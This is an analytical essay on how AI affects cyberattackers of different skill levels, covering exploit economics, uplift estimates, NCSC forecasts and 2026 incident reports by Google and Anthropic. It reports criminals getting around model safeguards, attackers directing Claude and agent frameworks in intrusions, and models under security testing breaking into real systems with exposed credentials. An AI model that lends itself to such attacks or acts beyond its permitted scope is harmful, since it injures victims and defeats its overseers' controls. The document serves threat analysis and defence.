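Well-funded criminals depend much less on others to package a flaw into a usable exploit. Of the 2025 flaws that VulnCheck linked to ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, 56.4% were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs using them had built exploits themselves or obtained them privately. Attackers who rent tools do mostly ignore published flaws, but their behavior is a poor guide to what attackers who make tools will do.

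### The passwords nobody used

Attackers can run short of time even when they have a good tool. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes two criminals who targeted companies in 2016. They hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and it found more than 100,000 working logins. The pair then listed the organisations they could get into and ranked them by the popularity of their websites, with Uber first.

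One of the two, Vasile Mereacre, later testified that they had not targeted any particular company and had copied their method from posts in online forums, Courthouse News reported. Inside GitHub they found a key to Uber's storage on Amazon's servers. They downloaded the names and contact details of 57 million users, along with 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and asked Uber for money.

According to Sanabria, they used only one other set of credentials before their arrest and left more than 99.99% of the working logins untouched. They had the knowledge, the tool and the access, but for each victim they still had to search the code, find a key, download the data and negotiate with the company. Sanabria concludes that there were too few attackers to exploit all the easy targets.

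The figure needs careful interpretation because other criminals could have used the same leaked passwords, many of the accounts presumably contained nothing worth stealing, and the case involved stolen passwords rather than a software flaw. Still, if attackers already have more opportunities than they can use, publishing one more flaw may mostly change which victims they choose. The exceptions are flaws that let a program attack thousands of machines and collect the money with almost no human effort per victim.

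### What cheaper exploits would change

If AI makes exploits cheaper to write, mass attackers can afford to target less common software that was previously not worth attacking. Under the corrected rule, an exploit is worth writing only if it reaches at least *C*(λ + δ)/*r* machines. Suppose each machine brings in $1 a year, and λ and δ are the same as before. An exploit that costs $3,000 then has to reach at least 5,100 machines, but one that costs $300 needs to reach only 510.

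Attackers' habit of using one exploit per software version would weaken too. The Internet Explorer pair shows this on a small scale, since the second exploit took almost no extra effort and attackers used both. Allodi and colleagues advise defenders that blocking the one exploit in circulation may be better than updating the whole program, and they infer that disclosing further minor flaws in the same version carries limited risk. Both conclusions depend on the second exploit taking a lot of effort. The conclusion about disclosure also applies only to mass attackers, since a spy who finds the first flaw blocked may benefit from reading about a second.

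Allodi found that when the price of an exploit doubles, the odds that attackers use it on a large scale roughly halve. If that relationship were causal and held over a wide range, cutting an exploit's price to a tenth would raise a 10% chance of mass use to about 53%. But the estimate comes from a few dozen packages in one market, and price may not have been the cause, because the cheaper exploits also tended to be older and had more time to spread.

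Writing the exploit is only part of an attacker's work, however. A package has to work on real machines, and VulnCheck attributes much of the growth in 2025 exploits to AI-generated code that included nonfunctional or misleading material. Even with a reliable tool, the Uber hackers would have the same backlog. AI that does the work on each victim could matter more than AI that writes exploits, and Sanabria reports that unskilled criminals have already used an AI tool to break into companies for about $50 each.

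Defenders can also use AI, which would raise λ. If owners patch twice as fast, raising λ from 1.5 to 3, the most that an exploit for 10,000 machines can earn falls from the yearly revenue of 5,882 machines to that of 3,125. Exploits would have to become 47% cheaper for attackers to be as well off as before. But faster patching helps only the owners who do it, and cheaper exploits would make unpatched machines more worthwhile to attack.

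Evidence up to mid-2026 doesn't show a large increase in newly exploited flaws. VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which had led to 126 catalogued flaws, and attackers had exploited one of those. These figures mainly test whether making flaws easier to find leads to more attacks. Making exploits easier to write should also speed up attacks on flaws found in other ways.

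The sources disagree on that question. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that "newly exploited vulnerabilities" jumped from 8% to 40% in the second quarter and warns of faster weaponization. Such a percentage can also rise because attackers use fewer old flaws, so counts are more informative. VulnCheck counted 191 flaws attacked within about a month of publication in the first half of 2026, 14% more than the 2025 average of 168 per half-year. That rise is too small to suggest that attacking has become drastically easier. But the count stops in June and covers only flaws with a public catalogue number, so it would largely miss the basic mistakes in companies' own websites that the criminals in Sanabria's account mostly used to get in.

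## What AI adds for attackers at each level of skill

A published report about a flaw gives every reader the same facts, but attackers still have to turn those facts into a working attack. Most lack the skill or time to do this, and AI models can do some of the work for them.

### Skill and labour as well as facts

The AI tools that matter most here are agents, which are models that can run software and act on other systems as well as write text. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their ability to use tools such as scanners and browsers, keep track of a plan over many steps, and try again when something fails. An agent supplies skill when it explains an advisory to someone who can't make sense of it. It can also supply labour, which the criminals who broke into Uber ran short of, by sorting through the files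 of a hundred victims overnight.

The skill a model provides also stays useful for longer than facts about a particular flaw. Reading about the PHP flaws is of little use against a server whose owner has installed the patch, but a model that helps someone exploit one flaw can help with next month's flaws too, as long as that person can still run it.

Models can also make published facts more useful. Koch cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the public descriptions of a small set of real vulnerabilities. One frontier model exploited a large share of them, while the other models and scanners tested did not. Many more people can act on an advisory with a model like that, which would raise the share of mass attackers who use a published flaw above the 2% assumed in the worked example.

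### Levelling and amplification

Uplift is how much more someone can do with an aid than without it. There are two hypotheses about who gets the most uplift from AI. Under levelling, the weakest attackers gain most, because a model supplies skills that they lack and experts already have. This would narrow the gap between elite and mass attackers. Under amplification, the gap would widen because experts gain most. They know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong, while a novice may waste a week on code that can't work.

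The same numbers can support these two seemingly opposite claims. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and AI makes each step somewhat more likely to succeed.

| Attacker | Each step, without AI | Whole attack, without AI | Each step, with AI | Whole attack, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 3% | 60% | 8% |
| Expert | 90% | 59% | 95% | 77% |

AI raises the novice's chance of success 2.5-fold and the expert's only 1.3-fold, so it appears to narrow the gap between them in relative terms. In absolute terms it appears to widen the gap, because the expert gets 18 extra successes in 100 attempts and the novice gets about five.

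The total harm AI adds depends on how many more attempts succeed, so the size of each group matters too. Suppose 5,000 novices and ten experts make one attempt each, and an expert's success does 100 times as much harm as a novice's. If a novice's success counts as one unit of harm, AI adds about 233 units from the novices and 183 from the experts. Anyone arguing for one of the hypotheses needs to say which measure they mean.

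### Nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on uplift for different attackers. They chose nine scenarios, ranging from hobbyists who send phishing emails (OC1) to top-priority state espionage (OC5). For each scenario, they estimated a year's losses:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

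They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the individual steps. The steps came from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that divides attackers' objectives into 14 types. They used incident data and case studies for the baseline, in which AI gives attackers negligible help, and a specialist reviewed each scenario.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers needed to connect test scores with crime, and they used two benchmarks to do so. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay for bug reports. For a given benchmark task, estimators judged what attackers could do with a model able to solve it. For example, they might estimate how many gangs would try ransomware on small firms in the next year, and how often the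 gangs would succeed.

The estimators considered the best models of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and a hypothetical model that solves every task in both benchmarks. The estimates for the 2025 models, compared with using no AI, were as follows.

| Level | Attack | Expected loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud | Up, by more than in any other scenario | Up |
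| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Up | No improvement |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Up | Up |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic to make it unavailable | Up | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Up | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Down | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Up | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Up | Up |
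| OC5 | Espionage | Down | Down |

The first and last rows suggest that AI narrows the gap between less and more skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between skill level and the size of the uplift in the other rows.

The design also prevents a clean comparison, because the attack changes along with the attacker. Phishing depends on fluent, personalised writing, which chatbots do very well, so the large uplift at OC1 may be due more to phishing than to hobbyists. A proper test of levelling would estimate how much AI helps hobbyists and spies with the same attack.

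The team also left out combinations it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This sensibly kept the work manageable, but it excluded the most alarming kind of levelling, in which novices start doing things that no novice does today. As Murray and colleagues point out, the baseline for amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant would be zero attempts, so an increase could not be expressed as a multiple of it.

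Two pairs of scenarios test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. In the ransomware pair, AI brought more attackers and many more successful attacks against small firms, but only modest increases against large ones. In the infrastructure pair, the number of groups attacking large sites grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks rose less at the large sites. The estimates therefore only weakly support the idea that AI will lead established groups to attack much harder targets.

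### Why the best spies seem to attack less

Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as the change in the number of attacks, whether or not they succeed:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

If AI doubled the number of attackers and let each one make 1.5 times as many attempts, volume uplift would be 3. In the model, volume uplift was largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords, which are the work of weaker attackers. With 2025 AI models, it was below 1 for espionage by OC5 attackers, the world's best-resourced spies. Taken literally, this means AI would make them attack less often.

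Murray and colleagues think this fall has two causes. The estimators expected the AI tools of the time to hinder such skilled teams and sometimes mislead them. The model also multiplies its four factors together, so small reductions compound. If all four fall by 10%, expected loss falls by 34%.

The other cause is a statistical quirk. The baseline estimates sometimes had a very wide, lopsided range of plausible values, and the estimators tended to replace it with a much narrower one. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the team used a distribution with this average:

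average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the best guess is ten operations a year, with or without AI. If the range is 5 to 100 without AI and 5 to 20 with it, the modelled average still falls by more than half, from about 24 operations to about 11.

Neither cause is a good reason to believe that AI reduces espionage. An agency can stop using a tool that doesn't help, so uplift should rarely stay below 1 for long. The estimators also acknowledged that a team this capable could probably limit the friction.

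### How much of the model is judgement

Nearly all of the uplift estimates are judgements, because no data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs. Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts to make estimates, and nine accepted. Those nine estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of expert. One human expert then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

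The team also had the simulated experts make estimates for the ransomware scenario, to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. This is a particular problem for volume uplift, which depends on two quantities and no probabilities. If both quantities were 70% too low, volume uplift would be too low by a factor of about 11.

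The human experts also expected AI to increase total losses far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The comparison between skill levels still holds if the simulated estimates are equally conservative for every kind of attacker, but not if they are especially conservative for spies. No human panel estimated the espionage scenario, so this can't be checked against human estimates.

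The human estimates also have problems. One expert, who apparently overlooked the baseline, predicted a value with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimates for phishing, where uplift was largest, are based on how well models do at tasks like cryptography and web security.

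The model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI and that defenders don't adapt. It measures harm in dollars, which suits ransomware much better than espionage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The reasons behind the estimates may be more useful than the numbers. For sabotage of large sites, the simulated experts repeatedly answered that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve both benchmarks probably could. If they are right, strong attackers may gain little from AI until models get past this narrow bottleneck, and then gain a lot. Measurements from 2025 would then suggest levelling, even if amplification followed a year later.

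### What a controlled experiment would have to measure

Controlled experiments could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers would randomly assign novices and experts to attempt the same security tasks with or without AI, then compare how often they succeed. Murray and colleagues consider such studies ideal but point out that they are expensive and sometimes impossible, because nobody can run a realistic trial of top state teams spying on their targets. A trial can also measure only the models that exist at the time.

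Even a well-run trial is biased towards finding that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts if its tasks are easy, because the experts have little room to improve. Suppose novices solve 10% of the tasks alone and 50% with AI, while experts solve 80% alone and 95% with AI. The novices gain 40 percentage points and the experts 15, but the experts could not have gained more than 20 however good the AI was. On harder tasks, where the experts started at 20%, they might well gain more than the novices.

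The researchers should also test the model alone. If it solves 50% of the tasks without help, the novices in this example have added nothing. They might still be dangerous, but calling them better hackers would be misleading. Their results would depend almost entirely on which model they could get.

A success rate would also fail to measure most of the labour that AI supplies. Suppose an expert can supervise 50 agents at once and a novice only two. Even if both have the same chance of success in each attack, the expert will have 25 times as many successes, but a trial that gives each person one task and a time limit would not show this difference.

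### When a model finishes the task alone

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests how well models attack computer networks by themselves. It uses ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. Two models have solved Zero Energy, its hardest range, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, published on 1 December 2026. The range had no planted flaw, so the models presumably had to find an unintended one.

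Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the spy agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves, called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". It told organisations to expose less of their technology to the internet and to patch within hours. The NCSC wrote in its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

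When a model can finish an attack alone, the user's skill matters less. Suppose that the model succeeds with probability *m*, and that the user takes over only when it fails and then succeeds with probability *u*. The overall chance of success is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*

Here is how improvements in the model affect a novice who would succeed 5% of the time unaided and an expert who would succeed 60% of the time.

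| Model succeeds alone | Novice with the model | Expert with the model | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 60% | 12 times |
| 20% | 24% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 52.5% | 80% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 90.5% | 96% | 1.1 times |

The model adds *m* × (1 − *u*) to the user's chance, so the less skilled person always gains more, both in percentage points and as a multiple. The formula assumes that people succeed as often on attacks where the model fails as on other attacks. Those attacks are probably harder for people too, which would make the expert's advantage shrink even faster.

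This is the best argument for levelling, but it applies only to a fixed task. Experts can leave agents the targets that a model can break into unaided and spend their own time on harder ones, where a model still needs direction. AI could then level differences in skill for the attacks that are common today while amplifying them for the most advanced ones.

A real attacker also has to choose a victim worth attacking, turn the access into money or intelligence, and avoid arrest, none of which a range includes. The attacker may also have to get around a model's safeguards first.

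As attackers need less skill, their budgets may matter more, because a richer attacker can run more agents. Sanabria's unskilled criminals paid about $50 per break-in. If each attempt cost that much, an OC1 budget of $1,000 would cover 20 attempts, an OC2 budget of $10,000 would cover 200, and an OC3 budget of $1 million would cover 20,000. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaching a company, the chance of getting in at least once would be 2% for OC1, 18% for OC2 and almost 100% for OC3.

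That calculation treats the attempts as independent. In practice, a model may fail the same way every time, and the company may notice the first few hundred attempts. Still, three attackers with the same model and no skill could get very different results because their budgets differ.

### What the NCSC expects

In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the following two years. Its May 2025 sequel, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, gives separate expectations for different kinds of attacker.

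| Attackers | What the NCSC expected in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| The most capable states | In the near term, the only attackers able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, since they have the money, data and expertise |
| Skilled groups that can adapt models or build their own | Highly likely to get better at finding and exploiting zero-days by 2027 |
| Most other groups | Almost certain to rely on commercial and open-source models, sometimes repurposed |
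| Novice criminals, hackers for hire and political activists | Uplift "from a low base" in opportunistic information gathering and disruption |

The NCSC mostly forecast amplification, but it also expected novices to gain with help from skilled criminals, who would get around the safeguards on existing models and sell AI tools as a service. Koch similarly argues that most small criminals won't become advanced hackers and that the main change will be "capability packaging". Koch expects that in 18 to 36 months, criminal services will include AI agents that let more attackers run campaigns with many steps.

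Exploit kits spread from a few skilled vendors to many customers. If AI follows that pattern, experts will gain first and novices will catch up later, so a study of novices using an ordinary chatbot would underestimate what novices will eventually be able to do.

The same 2025 assessment judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Less than 19 months later, two models solved Zero Energy, a simulated attack. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about real attacks, but it makes it much harder to assume that advanced attacks will keep needing skilled people.

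In 2025 the NCSC was asking which states could make full use of AI. In autumn 2026 it extended its projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. In its annual review, published on 3 November, the agency thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*. It names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure.

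The review also calls it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. That would be serious, but a single attack by a capable gang would make the forecast true, so it isn't a forecast about less skilled attackers.

The agency also expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology on a large scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Mass attackers have so far found many of these n-days too much trouble to exploit. If AI makes them easy enough to exploit, an advisory published years ago could start to cause harm that it didn't cause when it was new.

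The NCSC uses terms such as "highly likely" to describe the chance that something will happen, but it rarely estimates the size of the effect, which makes its forecasts hard to compare. A reader can learn that both states and novices will probably gain, but not whether the novices' gain will be ten times larger or ten times smaller than the states'.

The NCSC seems to think that AI will change the volume of attacks more than their type. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, it expects attackers to become faster and more efficient and to operate on a larger scale, probably without fundamentally changing their goals. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, blamed the coming danger on flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long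 and said that AI had not created new ways to attack.

The agency's figures fit that view. According to Constantin, 88% of the incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Because familiar methods work this well, many attackers probably need extra labour more than extra skill.

At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If that is right, AI's first large effect has been to let attackers do more of what they could already do.

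## Who has gained in recorded AI-assisted attacks

If AI is giving mass attackers the abilities of elite groups, some of the people caught using it should have had little skill beforehand and done something that used to take a specialist team. A skilled criminal who got more done with AI would be much weaker evidence. Investigators published many cases in 2026. The important facts in each are who acted, what they could do before, what AI supplied, and whether the flaw they exploited was secret, newly public or old.

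### Familiar weaknesses, more attempts

The NCSC's notice of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks". In these frameworks, originally written for authorised security testing, AI agents operate hacking tools. According to Martin, attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or with illegally resold access to other models.

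The agents tried one weakness after another in an organisation's internet-facing systems. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold from which an agent or a person could continue.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. Yet it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the uplift comes from how agents work. They are faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from each failure at once and cost little to run. The agency gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can find in minutes. A person could have found it too, but searching thousands of organisations for a few forgotten keys earned little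 for the time it took.

Suppose one organisation in 50 has left a key exposed, and a person paid $30 an hour takes five hours to check each organisation. Finding a key then costs $7,500 on average. If an agent can check an organisation for $1, finding a key costs $50. A thief who makes $1,000 from a typical key would not have searched before but would now, without having learned anything new. Cheaper labour makes searching worthwhile, just as cheaper exploits make it worthwhile to attack uncommon software.

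The AI companies' own accidents fit the same pattern. In the summer of 2026, models made by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems while undergoing security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

But a novice may gain more than labour. Many people can download a scanner but can't interpret its results. If an agent now interprets them, the novice has gained a skill, even though an expert would see nothing new in the attack. It may be impossible to tell from the victim's records whether the attacker was a novice with an agent or a competent criminal in a hurry. The NCSC's notice is therefore good evidence that attackers as a whole are using familiar knowledge, but it can't show how many of them could have used that knowledge a year ago.

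Artex was the framework that drew the most attention in November. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Elite and mass attackers who run the same software still differ in how they choose targets and whether they can stay hidden. Frameworks like Artex don't yet help much with hiding. The NCSC calls their activity noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future versions may be stealthier.

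### Google's findings in May, September and November

Google's May case did involve a secret flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes prominent cybercriminals who were planning a mass attack together, using a zero-day in a popular open-source program for administering computer systems. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code was full of textbook-like explanations and included a made-up severity score. Google told the vendor about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

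This is the best evidence that AI has given criminals new knowledge. The flaw came from a mistaken assumption by the program's developer. Fuzzers, which look for crashes, often miss such mistakes, but Google finds that models are increasingly good at detecting them.

The zero-day only let an attacker skip the second step of a login. The attacker still needed a valid password, so a mass attack would have required a large supply of stolen ones. Criminals had used zero-days before. If this group used to buy its exploits, AI let it do something it couldn't do for itself, but if it already had people who could find flaws, AI may only have saved them time.

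In September Google reported on a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the criminal stole thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. Google's researchers were struck by the campaign's speed and by how little a person had to do, but saw no new hacking technique in it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that groups with far more resources usually carry out operations of this size.

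The headline of SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* presents this as levelling, but the article identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group that the other two accounts don't connect with the theft. TeamPCP writes its own malware and had been compromising major repositories of open-source software since March. If SecurityWeek is right, AI helped capable criminals do the work of a larger group, which would be poor evidence about people who can't write malware at all.

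Google also found an AI platform called Recon, with a dashboard for organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud services. A system like Recon could have done much of the sorting that the criminals who broke into Uber lacked the labour to do. Neither those criminals nor Recon's owners needed a secret flaw.

On 16 November, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack run entirely by AI. Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that watches for patches to widely used software, infers what each one fixes, and writes and runs an exploit (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Data on one of their servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

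Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers fully automate both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. "Discovery" overstates what the system did, because it started from patches for flaws the vendor had already found and fixed. In September, Google had not seen anyone run a fully automated system for finding and exploiting zero-days against real targets, and this case doesn't change that.

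For mass attackers, however, this system could be more useful than a supply of zero-days. They already have more published flaws than they can use, and mostly lack the packaging that makes those flaws easy to exploit, which the system produces automatically. Its builders were probably skilled, but later users might not need to be. Google emphasises the low barrier to entry and thinks attackers are highly likely to keep using such frameworks.

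The hackers also had a script that deleted the hidden programs rival attackers leave on a server to get back in, so they evidently expected that others had already broken into some of the websites. If this was often true, the additional harm was smaller than the number of victims suggests.

AI can also produce exploits that don't work. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of the PHP patches in October, and Otto reports that most were nonfunctional and probably AI-generated. A novice who can't tell which exploits work gains little from a set that is mostly broken. An agent that can test its own exploits does some of that checking for the novice, so novices may gain much more from agents than they did from chatbots.

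### An activist, two students and a spy agency

Anthropic's evidence is more direct because the company can see what people ask its Claude models to do. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People often supervised while the AI did the hands-on work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

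In one case, a French-speaking activist used Claude in attacks on several European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that this campaign in particular shows AI narrowing the gap between state-backed groups and smaller operators. Attacking that many targets alone does resemble the work of a team. But some people who work alone are excellent hackers, so the case supports Anthropic's argument only if this activist was not one of them.

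The unskilled criminals in Sanabria's account, who used an AI tool to break into companies, are a clearer example. They presumably couldn't have run such a serious operation without the tool. Still, they mostly exploited basic mistakes in companies' own websites, something ordinary criminals could do long before AI. They rose to the level of competent criminals, which is far below that of the best spies.

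A Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report came closer to elite work. Its automated research programme found several zero-days in a major security product, which is Tier IV work on the Defense Science Board's scale. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. This is probably the strongest case for levelling in the 2026 record, but undergraduates can be experts, and the other members may have been more experienced. Finding zero-days is also only part of what a Tier IV team does.

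State groups gained as well. Anthropic matched one operation to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The operation targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. After stealing a software development kit from a maker of military drones, the attackers used Claude to work out the design of the drone's vision system, its parts and its suppliers. They also used Claude to rework their hacking tools whenever security products detected them. Attackers this skilled could already steal files, but Claude helped them understand what they had stolen and stay hidden for longer.

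An earlier report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful. Murray and colleagues' estimates for October 2025 models implied that AI would make the best-resourced spies attack less often. The Chinese campaign makes this even harder to believe, but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows how many organisations the group would have attacked without AI.

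States also use AI on publicly known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC's annual review, state-linked hacks often exploit flaws for which the victim hasn't installed an existing patch. Elite attackers, as well as mass attackers, therefore gain when AI reduces the work of exploiting known flaws.

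According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's report says that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. Even if that is true, the Russian operation shows that a state keeps many other advantages that an activist with Claude lacks. The spies had compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers to redirect travellers to systems they controlled. They also had a sustained interest in Ukraine's drone suppliers and presumably an employer who could use what they stole.

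Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, which roughly means coordinating many AI-run steps in one operation, had replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk users. This fits the idea that AI mainly supplies labour, since someone who can organise a large operation gains more from extra workers. The finding could also be partly an artefact, because when a model writes everyone's code, a company that watches the output will find it harder to see who was already skilled.

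Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders because automated tools do well when success is unambiguous, and an attacker soon finds out whether an exploit works. The same reasoning suggests that thieves who only need to get in should gain more than spies who need to go unnoticed, because a spy gets no clear signal that nobody has noticed. Midnight Blizzard partly got around this by monitoring whether security products flagged its tools. This gave it a way to measure stealth, which an AI could then work to improve.

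### What investigators miss

An AI company mainly sees misuse of its own models. Google doesn't believe that the criminals in its May case used its Gemini model, and it could study them only because it also investigates attacks. The system in the November case ran partly on models that the hackers hosted themselves. A Chinese espionage group that attacked American medical facilities ran its own model on cloud computers it had hacked, according to ITPro. Anthropic would see little or nothing of operations like these.

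Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Martin notes that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse, so a reader can't work out what share of the attackers were novices. All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Fable or Mythos-class models, so they could understate what either novices or spies would do with the best AI of 2026.

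Noisy attackers are also easier to catch. Suppose AI helps 100 criminal gangs and 100 spy teams equally, and investigators catch half of the gangs but only one in 20 of the spy teams. They will record 50 cases in which criminals gained and five in which spies did, which will look like strong evidence of levelling. Google found Recon on a server its owners had left exposed, the kind of mistake a careful agency tries to avoid. Some bias also runs in the other direction, because a company is more likely to investigate and publicise a Russian spy operation than another theft.

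Attribution is uncertain in several of the cases. Google calls the hackers in the November case Russian-speaking because of Russian comments in their code, but it has not named a group or state. People can copy code with comments in it, or add comments to mislead investigators. In the May case, even the involvement of AI is inferred from the code's style. Criminals who tidied up their code would leave fewer clues, so investigators have probably missed other AI-built exploits.

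Even when investigators are certain who carried out an attack, they can't tell from that how much the attacker gained from AI. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, finding that a criminal used AI is no longer informative. Investigators would need to know what the same criminal would have managed without it, and they seldom do. Usually the best they can do is look at the attacker's earlier operations, so it matters a great deal whether TeamPCP was behind the six-hour theft.

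The number of published cases also depends on companies' willingness to publish them. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, warned that companies will stop publishing them unless somebody rewards or requires it. A fall in published cases would therefore be poor evidence that misuse had fallen.

### Whether attacks have increased

Individual cases can't show whether AI has led to more attacks overall, and statements about the total seem to conflict. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency announced a marked rise.

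The NCSC dates the rise to September, so the attacks can't all have come after the annual review. It may have taken some weeks to recognise the pattern. The statements also use different comparisons. The one from early November compares exploitation with the surge in newly discovered flaws, of which the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. A moderate increase in attacks would seem negligible by comparison.

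The notice of 24 November is about AI-assisted attacks, including those that use a forgotten key rather than a software flaw. The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total number of attacks stays the same. This would happen if 50 out of 1,000 attacks a month used AI in August and 200 out of 1,000 did in November. The attackers would have changed their tools and perhaps saved some work.

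Google's count of exploited zero-days is better evidence that something has increased. It averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August, according to Otto. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 37 years. They are not independent, since one campaign can use several, and August may turn out to be an exception, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

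This is a rise in the use of secret flaws, whereas the NCSC saw only known ones. The two findings are compatible, because attackers may have used most of the 22 flaws against a few carefully chosen targets, while the agents in the NCSC's notice tried known flaws on many organisations. If so, both elite and mass attackers became more active in the second half of 2026.

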